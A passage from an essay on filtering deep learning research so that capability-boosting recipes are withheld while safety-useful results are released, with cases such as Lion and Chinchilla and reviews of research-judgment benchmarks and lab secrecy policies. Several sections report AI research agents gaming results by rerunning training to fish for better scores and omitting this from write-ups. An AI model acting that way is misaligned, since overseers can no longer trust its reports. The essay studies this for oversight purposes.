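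Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, and Moonshot and Zhipu later chose Muon for their large language models. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that Lion's abrupt sign function can prevent some models from converging, and describes a smoother variant meant to fix this. Lizhang Chen and colleagues explained Lion after its release, showing in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023) that weight decay of strength λ effectively keeps every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

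Lion would be an easy result for a filter to withhold. Safety researchers could learn little from an unexplained rule for updating weights, and their experiments would work with AdamW. Anyone who wanted to rebuild Lion would have to run another search, because no released explanation implies the rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls this kind of search inefficient because one run tested about 30,000 programs. That much computation would discourage a university group but not a company that trains large models. The rule also may not be hard to find again. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a different evolutionary search that used training runs of only 500 steps and also arrived at sign-based updates, combined with parts of Adam.

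### Knowing that something works

Announcing Lion's success without releasing its program would still have helped competitors. Suppose a company thinks that a search taking 3,000 chip-days has a 5 percent chance of beating AdamW. It would need an average of 60,000 chip-days per success. If it learns that such a search has succeeded elsewhere, it might raise its estimate to 50 percent, which would reduce the average to 6,000. These probabilities are invented, but they show how an announcement without technical detail can greatly reduce the compute a competitor expects to need to rebuild a recipe. Adding that the new optimizer needs less memory than AdamW would narrow the search.

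The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies such risks in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already available but hard to pick out among many others. He warns that clumsy secrecy can create this hazard, because someone who notices it may infer that the information is valuable.

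In deep learning science, the coefficients of a scaling law would be a data hazard, and the claim that current models are too large for their training data would be an idea hazard. A filter that removes coefficients deals mainly with the data hazard, but for Chinchilla the idea was more valuable. Even if DeepMind had announced only that a model with 70 billion weights had beaten Gopher using 5.9 × 10²³ training operations, it would have revealed the recipe, because dividing the operations by six times the number of weights gives 1.4 trillion training tokens.

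The curve of loss against compute has a milder form of this problem. The developer of Gopher would see that the compute that had given a loss of 2.00 could have given about 1.98, and would know that something in the training method needed correcting. The curve wouldn't show what, but model size would be one of the obvious things to check, and much smaller training runs would be enough to show whether it was the cause.

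Withholding can still be useful if the aim is delay. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, propose influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that risk-reducing ones come before risk-increasing ones. A protective technology may make a dangerous one safer, defend against it from outside or serve as a less risky substitute. By this standard, a filter succeeds if safety researchers finish using a result before others rebuild the recipe. A six-month delay would be enough for a safety test that takes three months to develop, but would achieve little for a treaty that takes ten years.

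The principle is harder to apply to research results than to finished technologies, because one result can belong to both groups. For example, safety researchers and product developers get μP at the same time. The operator can change the order of release only when a result has parts that can be released separately.

### Which outputs pass

The table applies both premises to the historical cases. The judgments about safety value are rough and come from no published measurement.

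| Case | Release | Withhold | Safety value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | loss against compute; one prediction per planned run | best split, coefficients and raw results | most of the value for forecasting |
| μP | the scaling rules | separately tuned settings for each module | nearly all, but the main gain escapes |
| Edge of stability | everything | nothing so far | all |
| Refuted account of batch normalization | everything | nothing | all |
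| Circuits in grokked networks | the circuits and how researchers found them | methods that speed up training | nearly all |
| Recall tasks | little | tests, scores and new layers | little |
| Lion | nothing | the rule and the news of its success | little to lose |

Verdicts and single predictions pass the filter if the operator limits the number of questions and users can't pool their answers. Refuted hypotheses and explanations of methods that developers already use usually pass. Impossibility results and diagnostic tests need case-by-case decisions, because knowing exactly why a design fails is a large part of knowing how to improve it. A new explanation doesn't pass if it implies a valuable recipe in a few lines. Formulas with coefficients and working code rarely pass.

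Most of the results that pass easily contain little of a recipe, so an ordinary laboratory could have published them without a filter. The filter matters only for scaling laws and Lion, where it could hold back something useful to developers with little harm to safety. Lion showed no gain in loss on the larger language models, so the scaling-law correction is the main saving that this filter might have delayed. Because the loss curve was public and the deciding experiments were cheap, the delay would probably have been months rather than years.

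## Who would run the filter and whether it would hold

A filter can protect a training recipe only if its operator recognizes the recipe, and only as long as whoever holds it doesn't use it. The operator could be a committee of researchers, an AI system or both. So far neither is a dependable judge of research, and organizations that withhold results have usually remained free to use them.

### How well people and models judge research

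*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and the model has to pick the higher-scored proposal.

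The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree on 77 percent. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so nearly all the other models' scores could be the result of guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing better on other tasks doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment.

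The researchers' own disagreements are just as discouraging for a filter. Before the discussions, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53 percent of the time. The 77 percent figure applies to the clearest cases, and a filter would also have to handle the rest. In the discussion transcripts, about 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and another 17 percent came from someone misreading the proposal.

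A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A real review board could take weeks and run experiments. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting.

Results from other sciences are similar. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated AI-written ideas based on their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and AI judges agreed with them only weakly. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Training on human judgments gives a system a model of people, so an AI without human models could not become a better reviewer this way.

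### Judging quality and judging misuse

The filter's operator needs to know what readers will do with a result that they could not have done without it. This is separate from the quality of the research. The argument for batch normalization was largely wrong, but the method sped up training. Developers have so far gained nothing from the theory of the edge of stability, though it is excellent.

Answering either question still requires predicting which techniques will work, and the researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about that. An operator also has to guess whether a gain will grow with scale, how easily a reader could derive the recipe and whether companies already have it. The last guess is especially hard because companies keep many training details secret.

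Small error rates matter when few results are dangerous. Suppose that 5 of every 100 results contain a valuable recipe, and that a reviewer classifies each kind correctly 77 percent of the time. The reviewer would catch about four of the five recipes but would also withhold 22 of the 95 harmless results. At 60 percent accuracy, the reviewer would miss two recipes and withhold 38 harmless results. *TASTE* measures choices between pairs, so its percentages don't transfer directly to this task, but the example shows how much safety research an unreliable filter could delay.

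*TastyBench* tests a related skill, predicting which papers will prove influential. It scores a paper by its citation velocity, the rate at which it gains citations. This requires no expert judges, but it favours work that people recognize quickly, and some of the most useful results were slow to attract attention. Researchers tried steepest descent under the spectral norm on deep networks nine years before Muon made it popular. Robert Jacobs and colleagues described mixtures of experts in 1991, but Google researchers didn't show their value in very large language models until 2017. An operator reviewing either result when it was new would have seen little reason to withhold it.

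People also make the opposite mistake. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model over concerns about misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. OpenAI faced the same forecasting problem, though with a trained model rather than a research finding.

An operator could better recognize which explanations to withhold by asking a trusted team, or AI agents, to derive a cheaper training method from each one before it is published. If they succeeded, the operator would have a good reason to withhold the explanation, but failure would be weaker evidence that it is safe to publish, since a later and more capable reader might succeed.

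### What automated researchers produce now

An automated researcher's reports would be a poor basis for these decisions. In Owen and Bye's experiment, the models had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even before the adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved only 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5's achieved none.

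Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An operator who trusted these documents would have withheld a useless method and perhaps told others that a valuable one existed.

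Automated researchers do much better when the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and shared the scores. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and worked on larger models too.

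For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was chosen for the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

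A filter should release methods like these if they don't also make models more capable. The experiment tested for lost capability instead, rejecting any method that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following scores fell slightly for all ten winning methods, so there is little sign that they make models more capable. A filter would need a version of this test that flags improvements.

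These experiments are only indirect evidence about an AI without human models, because all the agents in them had learned from human text. The agents also drew heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed one existing approach, and removing the literature review reduced the improvement from 29 to 21 percent of what was possible, though each figure comes from a single run. A system confined to synthetic tasks would have no such literature. It also could not work on sycophancy or deception, which involve what people believe and want, even though automated safety research has had its clearest success in that area.

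Such a system might be less able to mislead its judges, since it would know nothing about them. But it could still repeat a run until the score improved, which takes no knowledge of people. Repeating runs in this way accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed among 1,601 methods. The operator would therefore have to rerun the experiments.

Refuted hypotheses are among the easiest results for a filter to release safely, but Evans found that no AI model proposed a null hypothesis, the claim that an effect does not exist, without being asked. An operator would probably have to assign that work.

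The limits on automated research may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the relevant abilities, which are also getting harder to measure. If automated researchers improve faster than automated reviewers, the operator will face more valuable recipes but be no better at spotting them.

### How organizations have withheld research

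When dangerous results are hard to recognize, one response is to keep all results secret unless there is a reason to publish them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was studying the theory of alignment, adopted this policy in 2018 for most of its new research. Its staff had to decide explicitly to release a result, and usually did so because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nobody had to identify dangerous results in advance, but safety researchers elsewhere could not use or criticize the unpublished work.

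In late 2020, MIRI announced that the research behind this policy had made too little progress and that it would look for new approaches. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the secrecy kept anything useful from AI companies, and it may have protected very little.

Conjecture, a London AI company, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It classified information as secret, private or public, and only named people could know about a secret project. Limiting who inside a company knows a recipe is useful because employees talk to colleagues and change jobs. But Conjecture wrote and enforced its own rules, and there is little public evidence of how well they worked.

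The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) decides which projects to exclude before research begins. According to its *Research Projects*, it does not pursue work that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities, so nobody has to keep a recipe secret or resist using it. But CAIS still has to recognize such work, and must do so before there are any results to examine. The rule would probably exclude much of deep learning science.

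Google DeepMind restricted publication for commercial reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had made papers harder to publish and introduced a six-month delay for strategically important work on generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. That paper described the largest efficiency gain in this field, and Google's competitors built their products on it. The new rules kept such results from competitors, but Google could still use them.

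### Whether the filter binds the developer

DeepMind's policy is an example of a filter between a developer and the public. The developer publishes the harmless findings and can use the findings it withholds to train its next model. A leading developer already has the processors, data and engineers to benefit at once, and it benefits most from gains that grow with scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's coding agents speed up its research, so the same company may well have both the automated researchers and the large training runs.

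Such a filter can slow down competitors, but it doesn't delay the first dangerous system if the leading developer builds it. Suppose the leader is two years from building such a system and its nearest competitor is three years away. If the leader keeps private a training recipe that saves it six months, the first dangerous system still arrives six months sooner, just as it would have if the leader had published the recipe.

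The best argument for this design is that a larger lead gives the developer time to be careful. The leader in this example could spend the six months on safety tests and still be a year ahead. But it would have to give up the speed it had just gained, and pressure from investors and customers, along with fear of unknown competitors, would discourage that. A promise to use the time for safety would be more credible if someone outside the company could enforce it.

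Alternatively, the filter could bind the developer too. An institute that trains no large models could run the automated researcher and store the withheld recipes. It would have less reason to use them, though it might be tempted to sell them and would be a target for theft. A developer could also run the research itself under an agreement that lets inspectors examine its training code. Governments or donors would have to fund either arrangement, because companies have little reason to pay for recipes they can't use.

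Outside inspectors would struggle to prove some violations. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 2.4-fold efficiency gain lowers the avoidable loss by about 14 percent, and a 1.1-fold gain lowers it by less than 2 percent. An inspector who knew a model's compute and loss might notice the larger change, but better data could produce it too. The developer could also have found the recipe independently. Inspectors would need access to the training code and records of earlier experiments as well as the finished model.

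Some employees of AI companies support developing the tools this would require. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders had signed it, but no chief executives had. The letter is not binding, and without a binding rule, restraint would depend on the company that gains most from abandoning it.

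### How soon others would find the recipe

Even a filter that binds the developer can only delay the spread of a result, because someone else may make the same discovery. The delay varies enormously. Cryptography offers unusually clear examples, because academics independently found several results that governments and companies had kept secret.

| Result | First found in secret | Found independently | Delay |
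|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange over a public channel | 1974, British intelligence | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |
| RSA encryption | 1973, British intelligence | 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | 1974, IBM | 1990, Biham and Shamir | about 16 years |

Deep learning has far more researchers than cryptography had in the 1970s, and its experiments are quick to repeat. Two groups removed the transformer's warmup phase at about the same time. Two recent Brown University graduates trained and released their own version of the largest GPT-2 in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original. They followed a published description of the method, so this was replication rather than independent discovery. However, well-funded companies took two years to correct the first scaling law, even though they could afford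 the experiments that would have exposed the mistake.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or on hardware no more powerful than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Many small companies and universities could therefore rediscover a withheld method of this kind. Methods that take more compute to develop are more likely to stay secret, because their compute requirements have roughly doubled each year.

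These estimates are for projects that succeeded. A group that doesn't know which idea will work may spend much more on failures, but many groups are searching at once. Suppose ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of finding a recipe in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If AI tools doubled each group's chance to 20 percent, the probability would rise to 89 percent. Groups that read the same papers don't search independently and can all make the same mistake, so the real figures would be lower.

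AI systems are not yet good at this search. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six language models, based on research available up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered many of the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely matched their concrete approaches. This suggests that current AI would find it harder to guess a withheld recipe than the general direction that led to it. However, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents already make progress where success is easy to verify. It is very easy to verify that a training recipe reaches a given loss with less compute, so such recipes may be among the first results that AI systems learn to rediscover.

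The filter's operator can't predict when someone else will publish a training recipe, but can watch for it. After that, withholding the explanation behind the recipe protects almost nothing, so safety researchers should get the explanation at once.
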